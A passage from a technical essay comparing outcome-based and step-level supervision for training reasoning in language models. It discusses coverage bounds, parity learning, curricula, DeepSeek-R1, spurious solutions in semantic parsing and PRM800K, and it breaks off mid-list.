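Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO, which trains language models on comparisons between pairs of answers. In the small table, C after A and C after B would be different steps with separate rewards, so the missing attempt's total could not be worked out from the three recorded totals. The ten-step task would have 1,024 unrelated totals instead of 11 unknown numbers.

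Coverage also gets worse quickly as answers get longer. If a new policy makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely than the old one did, the whole answer becomes 145 times as likely. If each token becomes 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about $5\times10^{20}$ times as likely.

Theorem 1 still holds in this case, but its guarantee is very weak. The standard guarantees for step rewards contain the same enormous $C_{\text{sa}}$, so totals are still no worse by this standard, but neither kind of data has a useful guarantee. If all the reward is on the last step, the two kinds of record hold the same information. When a mathematician marks the fourth line of a proof as wrong, the mark is extra information about why the attempt failed. It isn't one of the rewards that add up to the verdict, and the theorem does not compare learning with and without it. For language models,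 Jia and colleagues' theorem does not support their suggestion that any advantage of process supervision seen in experiments probably comes from the limits of current algorithms rather than from a real statistical difficulty.

A coarser definition of the state might restore some of the benefit, because many attempts would then share states again. Emadi treats "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" as the same state because they have the same mathematical content. For Theorem 1 to apply, the later steps and their rewards would have to depend only on that content, and the data would have to cover it well.

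Emadi says his problem is outside the scope of Jia and colleagues' theorem, because coverage in his problem gets exponentially worse with the number of steps. He assumes that each step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step by at least a fixed proportion. He then proves that the number of final results needed to judge a step grows exponentially with its distance from the end. In one of his examples, a million results are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end, but with stronger blurring the limit falls to 32 steps.

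This barrier is less serious if the only goal is right answers. In the example, a step 110 steps from the end changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. The learner can't detect whether the step was good because, given how the system continues, the step hardly affects the outcome. The same step might matter a great deal if the system's later steps were more reliable, and it matters to anyone who wants the reasoning itself to be valid.

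*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method of training language models with rewards for final outcomes may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the starting model.

### Learning while collecting the data

Jia and colleagues assume that somebody has already collected the attempts. A model in reinforcement learning makes its own, so it also has to find the good steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case. They replace coverage with *coverability*, $C_{\text{cov}}$, which is the best state-action coverage that any single dataset could offer for all the policies under consideration. If the candidate functions for rewards and values have about $d$ adjustable numbers, their method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after roughly

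$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^{3}}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

attempts, again with totals between 0 and 1. This is only about $H$ times as many as a comparable method needs with step rewards.

In each round, the method chooses a pair of guesses, one about the step rewards and one about the values, favouring pairs that fit the data and predict a high reward. It then makes $H$ attempts with the policy derived from that pair, switching to a fixed, arbitrary policy after one step in the first attempt, after two in the second, and so on. Because the endings always come from the same policy, the total rewards show how good the different beginnings were.

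Fitting the step rewards first and choosing a policy afterwards, as in the method for recorded data, can fail here. Chen and colleagues give an example with two steps in which only the second choice matters:

| | First step | Second step, option 1 | Second step, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Wrong guess | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both rows give a total of 0.39 for an attempt with option 2. A learner that starts with the wrong guess chooses option 2, gets the 0.39 it predicted, and so keeps choosing it, even though option 1 would have earned 0.40. The loss of 0.01 is small, but further attempts will not correct it.

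The method that avoids this trap must search all the candidate functions, which is too slow for large problems. For tasks where the result of each step is certain, as when a model adds a token to a text, Chen and colleagues have a simpler version that doesn't need separate step rewards. This version still depends on coverability, so it still has the problem with whole-text states.

They also constructed a two-step task in which totals are exponentially worse than step rewards. The task hides a secret direction $v$ in a space with $d$ dimensions, chosen from a long list of candidates. The learner picks a direction $a$ from the list as its first step. Write $x$ for the match between $a$ and $v$, which is 1 if they are the same and at most 2/3 otherwise. The two steps then earn, on average,

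$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[\max(x-\tfrac23,\,0)+x+1\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\,(1-x).$$

When we add these together, $x$ cancels out everywhere except in the first term, which is zero unless the guess is exactly right:

| Match $x$ | Reward for step 1 | Reward for step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

With step rewards, the learner finds out how close each guess was. If the rewards were exact, $d$ suitable guesses would give $d$ linear equations, enough to calculate $v$. With noisy rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough. With totals, every wrong guess looks the same, so the learner has to go through the list. In 100 dimensions the list can have more than 600 million entries, and its length grows exponentially with $d$. The exact cancellation is artificial, but an ordinary pass-or-fail verdict can also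 give no information about how close an attempt came.

This result is consistent with Theorem 1, because coverage in the task is very poor. If a dataset tries all the candidate directions equally often, each appears once in 600 million attempts, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ for the best policy is at least 600 million. Under the theorem, learning from totals may then require a number of attempts proportional to that. The same is true under Chen and colleagues' bound, since coverability is just as bad. If the data used the right direction in one attempt out of ten, the learner could soon identify it from the higher totals. With step rewards the learner doesn't need coverage, because they follow a linear pattern, absent from the total, that lets it work out the value of directions it has never tried.

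## Why learning from answers needs some success to begin with

In the hidden-direction task, a learner that sees only totals never gets enough signal to start learning. It does no better than chance even on its training examples, and more of them may not help. This differs from a shortage of examples, where a learner usually fits the ones it has but gets new ones wrong, and more data helps.

Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, produced both failures with a single task. Each black-and-white image contains three small shapes, at various rotations and in two sizes, and a network has to answer whether all three are the same shape. These are the error rates for three amounts of training data:

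| Network and training | Tested on | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, answers only | training images | 50.6% | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| Convolutional network, answers only | new images | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Two-part network, answers only | training images | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-part network, answers only | new images | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
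| Two-part network, shapes labelled | new images | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

The convolutional network, a standard design for images, never began to learn. The two-part network, which examines each of the image's 64 squares separately and then compares the results, learned all its training images. It made fewer errors on new images as the training set grew, so its problem was a lack of data. Adding labels for the shape in each square reduced the errors much faster, but it also gave the network 65 labels per image instead of one.

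Neither half of the task is hard to learn on its own. An ordinary network learned to compare the shapes perfectly when given their identities, and the first part of the two-part network learned to recognise them in one pass through 40,000 labelled images. The difficulty came from learning both halves at once from only a yes-or-no answer. In another experiment, Gülçehre and Bengio trained a two-part network on a stream of new images, and its error was still 50.1% after 1.58 million images. A similar network that also rescaled the output of its first part reached 27.5% error after about a million.

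Such a small change matters because the training method and the design of the network help determine whether learning starts. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, later solved the same task from answers alone, using newer training methods and a generic network with 98.5% fewer parameters. The network reached 1% error with the same 80,000 images. They then made a harder task, in which the network must determine whether eight symbols form four matching pairs. After 100 million images, two well-known image networks still did no better than chance.

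### Parity gives no credit for being close

*Parity* is the clearest case of a missing signal. The input is a string of $d$ bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even. If the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, the input 10110 has three 1s in those positions, so the answer is "odd".

Very few examples are enough to identify the secret positions. With 30 bits there are about a billion possible sets of positions, and each random example rules out half of the wrong ones on average, so after 40 examples there is a 99.9% chance that only the right set remains. Each example is also a linear equation, so a computer can find the answer quickly with school algebra. Yet the neural network that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained on this problem in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* did no better than chance once the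 input reached about 30 bits.

Any two different sets of positions give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that gets every position right except one is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss. Gradient training relies on small changes that reduce the error, and here almost none do.

Write $p_w(x)$ for the network's output, $w$ for its weights and $h(x)$ for the right answer, which is $+1$ or $-1$. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is

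$$\nabla F_h=\mathbb{E}[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)]-\mathbb{E}[h(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)].$$

Only the second term depends on which positions are secret. It measures how strongly the answers correlate with the directions in which the network can change. The $2^d$ possible parity functions are uncorrelated with one another, like perpendicular axes, so their squared correlations with the network can't add up to more than a fixed total $G^2$, the average squared size of $\nabla p_w$. Spread over all the functions, this gives

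$$\text{average squared signal}\;\le\;\frac{G^2}{2^d}.$$

For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that identifies the secret positions is typically at most 1/33,000 of $G$. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so each update would need about a billion examples for the signal to match the noise. The bound holds for every network design, including deeper ones.

*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that the bound does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, can never learn parity, and suggests that carefully chosen starting weights might make this possible. The problem is also much easier when few positions matter. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three secret positions out of 50, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that ordinary gradient training learns parities over a few bits.

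### How intermediate targets restore the signal

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network to compute parity from images. Each image showed one straight line sloping up or down, and the answer depended on whether a set of images had an odd or even number of downward slopes. Training on the answers alone worked for sets of one or two images. With three, the network made no progress in 20,000 updates, and the useful part of the gradient was so small that rounding errors could have hidden it. When they also labelled the slope of each line, the network found a good solution within 2,500 updates, however many images they used.

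An intermediate target helps because it depends on fewer unknowns. If a label gives the parity of two of the 30 bits, there are 435 possible pairs, and the bound on the signal becomes $G^2/435$ instead of $G^2/2^{30}$. Once the network has learned that parity, it can combine the result with another bit, and repeat this for the remaining bits.

Rewards for final answers have the same weakness. Suppose a model works out a parity in ten steps, and each mistake flips the running result. The final answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. If each step is right with probability $q$, the pass rate is

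$$\tfrac12\big[1+(2q-1)^{10}\big].$$

For $q=0.8$ this is 50.3%, compared with 10.7% for the ten-step system described earlier, where a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The verdict now provides almost a full bit of information, but almost none about the individual steps. Getting a particular step right raises the chance of a right answer by only $0.6^9$, or one percentage point. Detecting this effect with the looser of the two tests used for the earlier system takes about 62,000 attempts, instead of 32. With $q=0.6$ it takes about 16 trillion. A learner needs a success rate that changes when its steps improve, and a high pass rate does not guarantee this.

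*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that the $1/2^d$ limit also applies to a policy gradient with a reward only at the end. When every step is rewarded instead, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) can learn the whole chain in a single update. The reward compares each step with the correct result given what the model wrote before it, even if that was wrong. The model can therefore learn the fifth step while its fourth is still unreliable.

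A model that trains on worked traces but continues from its own earlier steps, however, has to learn the steps in order, with one update for each, because the labels for later steps are correct only if the earlier steps are. Trainers usually avoid this by showing the model the correct earlier steps.

The theorem shows learning in a single update, but it assumes the exact average gradient and a network restricted from the start so that each step uses only the results of the previous one. This restriction stands in for pretraining and removes much of the difficulty.

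### Short problems that make long ones learnable

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, showed that a model can learn to reason in steps from final answers alone, provided that some of the problems are short. Their model receives a shuffled list of arrows that form two chains of equal length, and a starting point. It has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. For example, the arrows

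$$7\to1,\quad 2\to6,\quad 3\to7,\quad 8\to2,\quad 1\to5,\quad 6\to4$$

form the chains 3, 7, 1, 5 and 8, 2, 6, 4. If the starting point is 7, the answer is 5.

The model writes one point at a time and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. Its reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one. Following the arrows is the efficient method, but a model that moves back and forth along the right chain before reaching its end gets the same reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no transformer of fixed depth can always give the answer in one step.

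A problem is *simple* if it starts near the end of its chain. For a chain of $n$ points, let $Q(i)$ be the probability that the starting point is the $i$th. The *$s$-simplicity mass* is the share of problems that start within $s$ steps of the end:

$$c=\sum_{i=n-s}^{n-1}Q(i).$$

If a chain has 12 points and the first 11 are equally likely starting points, the 3-simplicity mass is 3/11.

The positive theorem covers training sets in which a share $c$ of the problems start within a fixed distance of the end, and the rest start far away. After a training time of at most about $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, every move the model makes follows an arrow with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds for any starting point, even one further from the end than any in training. The gap between short and long problems is probably needed only for the proof, since training also worked in experiments without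 the gap.

The negative theorem applies when every training problem starts more than some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. Training then leaves the model's behavior almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

Both results depend on the model being equally likely to finish at either end after it jumps to a point that isn't next to its current one. Suppose a model otherwise follows the arrows but makes a jump at 20% of its moves. Starting two steps from the end, it avoids jumping 64% of the time, so it gives the right answer 82% of the time. Starting fifty steps from the end, it gives the right answer 50.0007% of the time. If training cuts the rate of jumps to 19%, accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points on the short problem and 0.0006 on the long one. The short problem therefore gives a signal about 1,300 times as strong, and training on it teaches the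 model to follow the arrows, which the model also needs for the long problem.

The theorems apply to a very simple one-layer transformer trained on exact average gradients. The model must also start with a slight bias towards moving forwards along the arrows, which again stands in for pretraining. Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these simplifications in experiments. They trained a model on 12-point chains with starting points at most four steps from the end, and it solved every test problem, including those that needed 11 steps. A model trained on the full range of starting points solved 99.3% of them.

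They then tried ordinary language models with about 3 billion parameters. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations linking 15 variables, all of them 0 or 1, and the model had to find the value of one variable. The longest chain of dependencies leading to that variable determined the difficulty. All the test problems had chains of 14:

| Chains in the training problems | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
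|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Both models stayed close to chance when trained on exactly the kind of problem in the test, while models trained only on shorter chains solved nearly all of the test problems. Every version of Qwen made about 410,000 attempts, so a smaller number of attempts does not explain the failure.

Variety does not explain the difference either. Qwen reached 96.8% when it trained on three levels of difficulty that included an easy one, but only 52.9% when all three were hard. Training on very easy problems alone also failed, so the model needs some longer problems.

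A separate experiment used a much smaller model that had already trained on worked traces of similar problems. The model had 128 attempts at each test problem, all of which required 20 arithmetic operations. After training only on problems of that length, it found at least one right answer for 43% of the test problems. After training on problems with 10 to 20 operations, it did so for 85%. One right answer in 128 attempts is a much easier standard to meet than ordinary accuracy.

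All these problems are artificial, and they are ideal for transfer from short problems to long ones because every step uses the same few operations. Training on short history questions would prepare a model less well for long ones.

### What DeepSeek-R1 started with

R1-Zero learned difficult mathematics from final answers, without a curriculum of short problems or labels on its steps. This seems to contradict the idea that final answers provide too little information to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the accuracy and format rewards had equal weight. Programs checked the mathematical answers and ran the model's code against tests, and no learned model scored its steps or attempts.

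The model could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt for the first 8,200 updates, and 65,536 after that. Its accuracy and the length of its attempts both jumped when the limit increased. It scored 77.9% on AIME, and 86.7% when it made several attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer. It also scored 95.9% on MATH500 and did better than 80% of human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

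The number of problems behind these results is less certain than the number of attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 80,000 reasoning problems, but it also reports 1.6 passes through the training data, which at 32 problems per update would imply about 208,000.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek says this data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then identify and improve.

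R1-Zero's base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve about 0.1%. If every training problem had a pass rate of 15.6%, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. By contrast, a model that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular two-token answer about once in 10 billion attempts, and R1-Zero's whole training run had 5.3 million attempts.

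Pretraining on text partly trains a model on reasoning steps. When a web page contains a worked solution, next-token prediction gives the model a target at every line, much as the labelled shapes did for Gülçehre and Bengio's network. R1-Zero had therefore already learned from a vast number of written solutions. Its results show that final answers can be enough to improve a model that has a useful pass rate, but not that they could have produced that pass rate in the first place.

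Pretraining does not always help. Gülçehre and Bengio also pretrained the first part of their network to reconstruct pieces of the images, without labels. The network's error on new images stayed at about 50%, perhaps because reconstructing a shape doesn't require treating its rotated versions as the same.

The experiments with a single training problem fit this explanation, because the model that Wang and colleagues trained already had some success at the start. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, more than training on larger datasets did. A problem written to combine several subjects worked even better. One mathematics problem can't contain much chemistry, so the model must already have had the relevant knowledge.

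Scores can also rise under random rewards, as in the experiments by Mao and colleagues. To measure how much the right answers contribute, a study has to compare rewards for right answers with random rewards on the same model, and preferably repeat this in other model families.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training can give a model new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out both positions. One is that reinforcement learning only strengthens what the model can already do, because the model learns from its own attempts and receives no reward if it never produces a correct solution. The other is that training can create new lines of reasoning by combining skills the model already has.

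Much of the evidence comes from a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model's pass rate on a problem is $p$, its chance of solving that problem at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose training raises the pass rate on a problem from 1% to 50%. With one attempt, the trained model is 50 times as likely to succeed. With 256 attempts, the original model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and the trained model is practically certain to. If the two models have about the same pass@k at large $k$, training has mostly made solutions the original model could already find more likely.

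*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* cites experiments in which pass@k rose substantially after training as evidence that models can gain new abilities. These experiments used artificial tasks such as Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The paper's own theory and experiments support the view that a model can learn from simpler subtasks it can solve, and then build longer solutions that it did not produce before.

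The ten-step example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose training raises the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 95%. No step is new to the model, but its pass rate on a 100-step problem rises from about one in 5 billion to one in 169. In practice, nobody would have seen the original model solve that problem, even with many samples. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether "ability" refers to the individual steps or the whole solution.

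The language-model results of Ran-Milo and colleagues are a real example of this. Qwen could presumably solve a single equation before training, but it needed practice on shorter chains to solve chains of 14 reliably. This is good evidence that training on outcomes can teach a model to combine skills over longer chains, but much weaker evidence that such training can teach a skill the model lacks.

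*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) examines which parts of the reasoning change with training. It cites findings that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. In one of the cited studies, starting the answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for the model Qwen3, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The paper's own experiments intervene in a base model as it works on hard competition problems. According to its subtitle, training contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make".

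These findings favour the view that current training mostly sharpens existing skills, at least in the models and problems studied. But changing a few of a model's decisions can still determine whether it solves a long problem, for example when it can check its work but almost never does.

### Choosing problems by pass rate

If learning needs some success, trainers can choose problems that provide it. With GRPO, a group of $G$ attempts gives a signal only if the results are mixed, which has probability

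$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Pass rate | Groups with a signal | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 50% | more than 99.9% | 16 |
| 90% | 81% | 20 |
| 99% | 15% | 108 |

Filtering out the problems at both extremes therefore saves a lot of computation. But the trainer has to estimate the pass rates first, and estimates from small samples can be inaccurate. A problem with a 5% pass rate has a 66% chance of producing no success in eight attempts, so a filter based on eight attempts would often discard problems the model could have learned from.

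The pass rates also change as the model improves. The ten-step system gets each step right 80% of the time, so it solves a five-step problem 33% of the time and a thirty-step problem 0.12% of the time. If practice on five-step problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, its pass rate on thirty-step problems rises to 4.2%. A problem that gave almost no signal at the start of training becomes usable, so filtering it out permanently would have been a mistake.

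A *curriculum* uses this effect deliberately by moving from easier problems to harder ones. It works only if practice on short problems improves the steps needed for long ones. The order of the problems may matter less than their range of difficulty, since Ran-Milo and colleagues mixed all the difficulties from the start. A mixture is also simpler, because there is no need to decide when the model is ready to move on, but it uses some attempts on problems that are still too hard or have become too easy.

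Filtering by pass rate can fail completely when answers are easy to guess. A model that guesses on yes-or-no problems has a pass rate of 50%, and 99% of its groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. By this measure, the hardest equations in Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiment were ideal training problems, but neither model learned to solve them. A trainer can reduce this risk by asking for answers that are hard to guess, such as the values of all 15 variables instead of one. Guessing would then succeed about once in 33,000 attempts, but the model might solve the problems so rarely that it would still need shorter ones to get started.

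## Right answers from wrong steps, and step labels made by people

Bad reasoning can earn a reward even where a blind guess would almost never succeed, because different chains of steps can lead to the same answer. A *spurious solution* is a chain of steps that reaches the right answer for a wrong reason. The clearest examples come from systems that turn a question into a database query, since anyone can rerun the query on different data and check whether it still returns the right answer.

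### One question, several queries

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, studied 14,152 questions about tables from Wikipedia. The training data give the answer to each question but not the query that produces it. One question asks where the last first-place finish in this table occurred:

| Year | Venue | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Hungary | 2nd | 47.12 |
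| 2003 | Finland | 1st | 46.69 |
| 2005 | Germany | 11th | 46.62 |
| 2007 | Thailand | 1st | 182.05 |
| 2008 | China | 7th | 180.32 |

The answer is Thailand. One correct query finds the lowest first-place row in the table and returns its venue. Another returns the venue of the first-place row with the latest year. Two incorrect queries also return Thailand. One picks the first-place finish with the longest time, and the other subtracts 1 from the year in the bottom row and looks up the venue for 2007. A trainer who checks only answers has to give all four queries full credit.

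Pasupat and Liang searched for every query up to a fixed size and found that an average of about 25,000 per question gave the right answer. Many were different ways of writing the same calculation, but they still fell into an average of 1,237 groups that gave different answers on other tables. At most one of these groups can be right for an unambiguous question.

### Why training settles on short wrong programs

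Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, trained a system to carry out written instructions about people in coloured shirts and hats. The system writes a program and earns a reward of 1 if everyone ends up in the right place. The correct program for moving the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue has six tokens (yellow, hasHat, blue, hasShirt, leftOf, move). A spurious program with four tokens (red, hasShirt, 1, move) sends the person in the red shirt to position 1. It earns the same reward if the man in the yellow hat is also wearing a red shirt and position 1 happens to be the right place. Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that gave the right result, and nearly all were spurious.

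Suppose an untrained system chooses at random among ten tokens at each point. It writes the spurious four-token program once in 10,000 attempts and the correct six-token program once in a million, so it finds the spurious one 100 times as often. About 99% of the reinforcement from a policy gradient therefore goes to the spurious program. If each program has its own adjustable score, the gap between the scores widens during training, even though both programs earn the same reward. The system may never write the correct program often enough to learn it.

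More attempts at the same problem would eventually show that a useless step makes no difference, but they can't expose a spurious program that gives the right result every time. Other problems can help, because a program that looks for yellow hats is right for every instruction that mentions one, while spurious programs usually follow no consistent pattern across instructions. This is not always enough. One standard method, which searches for the most probable programs and trains on those that give the right result, put 89% of its probability on a single spurious program for one training example. On new instructions, it identified people only by their position in the line, never by their shirts or hats.

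Guu and colleagues added randomness to the search, so that it also tried improbable programs, and weighted the programs that earned a reward more equally. The share of five-instruction sequences that ended correctly rose to 46.2%, from 32.5% with the standard method and 33.9% with a policy gradient. On a different set of instructions with simpler programs, the changes did not improve on the policy gradient (37.1% against 37.3%).

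### Testing queries on altered tables

Pasupat and Liang used the fact that a spurious query usually fails when the data change. They made 30 altered versions of each table by redrawing the contents of its columns, then ran every query on them. These are the results for the question about first places:

| Query | Original table | One altered table | Another altered table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest row with a first place | Thailand | China | Finland |
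| First place with the longest time | Thailand | Germany | China |
| Year in the bottom row, minus 1 | Thailand | China | China |

The query that subtracts 1 from the year gets the right answer on one of the altered tables by luck, so testing on a single altered table is not enough. For each question, Pasupat and Liang picked the five altered tables that would best separate the groups of queries, and crowd workers answered the question on each of them.

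Checking queries against five altered tables removed 98.3% of the spurious ones when the answers were error-free and 92.1% when crowd workers supplied the answers. The second figure excludes about a fifth of the questions. For 11.3% of questions the workers' answers eliminated every query, and for another 9% they eliminated the correct ones. A more lenient rule, which let a query disagree with the workers on one table, left only 3% of questions without a query but removed only 78% of the spurious queries. If a question starts with more than 20,000 wrong queries, a 92.1% cut can still leave well over a thousand.

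The extra labels in this experiment were all final answers, and nobody labelled individual steps. The answers exposed wrong steps because each came from different data. Someone could test a solution to a mathematics problem the same way by changing the numbers, if the solution is a general procedure and not a single calculation.

### Labelling the query instead of the answer

The direct alternative is to give the system the correct query. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, provided queries for 4,737 questions about Freebase, a large public database of facts. They trained the same system twice on 3,098 of the questions, once with only the answers and once with the queries as well, and tested it on the other 1,639. Adding the queries raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of returned answers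 that are right with the share of right answers that are returned, from 66.8% to 71.7%. It also raised the share of questions with a completely correct answer from 58.8% to 63.9%.

The labels helped by excluding spurious queries from training. For a question about the songs Justin Bieber writes, the system trained on answers looked up the tracks he had recorded instead of the music he had composed. The two lists overlap enough to make the wrong query look good. Yih and colleagues suspect the labels would help less in a smaller database, where fewer paths lead from the question to the answer.

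Most researchers expected query labels to be expensive. Yih and colleagues built an interface that broke the work into three choices: the main person or thing in the question, its relation to the answer, and any further conditions. They then had one expert label 50 questions in both ways. Finding the answers on the Freebase website took an average of 82 seconds per question, while building the query took 21 seconds. The answers were completely correct for 92% of questions by the first method and 94% by the second. (The crowd workers who had made the original dataset got 66% of the same questions right.)

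Queries were quicker partly because many questions have a long list of answers, and one query produces the whole list. The interface also suggested likely choices, and most of the questions were simple. The test shows that labelling steps need not take longer than labelling answers, but with one expert and 50 questions it can't establish how long labelling takes in general. The result depends on having a short, formal description of the steps. A mathematical solution in ordinary English has no such description, so someone has to read it.

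### The same answers with worse steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model. In the version trained on final answers, the model started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. It then trained on the solutions that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. In the version trained on worked traces, the model imitated the solutions people had written for the dataset.

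Some versions then trained further on solutions or steps that a reward model had scored highly. The *outcome reward model* learned to predict whether an attempt would end in the right answer. The *process reward model* learned from people's judgments of whether the steps so far were correct. In testing, each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by taking the most common final answer or by weighting the solutions with a reward model's scores.

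Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems that a system answers wrongly. *Trace error* is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. People judged the steps by reading 200 solutions from each system.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
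| Final answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked traces | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked traces, then final answers | most common answer | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked traces | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked traces, then final answers | outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Worked traces | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
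| Outcome reward model's scores | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Worked traces, then outcome reward model's scores | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Worked traces, then process reward model's scores | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two systems get almost the same number of final answers right, although the first needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per problem and the second needed hundreds. The gap is much wider when the steps are checked too. The first system gave a right answer with no marked error in its steps on about 61% of problems, and the second on about 69%.

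The two measures disagree because the training filter checked only the final answer. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The system trained on final answers wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. In another problem, it calculated that a leaking boat had taken on 1.6 litres of water, then gave the correct answer of 16. A filter that checks only final answers keeps solutions like these, and the model learns to imitate them.

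Some of these errors are closer to bad wording than to bad reasoning, and readers often disagreed about them. The trace error for training on final answers falls from 19.8% to 7.9% if an error counts only when both readers marked it, and rises to 31.7% if one reader is enough. For training on worked traces, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%. Training on final answers has the higher error under either rule, but small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

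In the table, training on an outcome reward model's scores, instead of directly on final answers, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the reward model had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77%. They suggest that it is easier for a network to learn to recognise a bad step than to check the final answer by working it out itself. This would make step labels partly unnecessary in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. They warn that this may not hold elsewhere, and it would be unlikely to hold for the questions about tables, where thousands of wrong queries give the right answer.

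### PRM800K and the choice among many solutions

Uesato and colleagues had people label the steps of only 1,560 solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced a much larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH collection of competition problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the right final answer but not a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method.

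Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, not to train a model to solve problems. They tested how well this model and an outcome reward model could each pick a right solution from a large pool. For each of 500 test problems (the set now known as MATH500), GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, multiplied these probabilities, and chose the solution with the highest product. Its choice had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the pool got larger.

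GPT-4 solved one trigonometry problem in about 0.1% of attempts, or roughly two out of 1,860, and the process reward model picked a correct solution. But in a problem about two people swapping coloured balls, the reward model missed an error in the solution it chose, which counted five favourable cases where there are ten.

The process reward model was right 72.9% of the time when choosing among 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams. The outcome reward model was right 63.8% of the time, and the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time. GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers, because its training data predated these exams.

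However, the two reward models had trained on different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, chosen at random, while PRM800K consisted mainly of wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. Human labels for this would have cost too much, so the large process reward model played the part of the human labeller. Three small reward models trained on identical solutions:

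- one learned where the first wrong step was, according to the large model;
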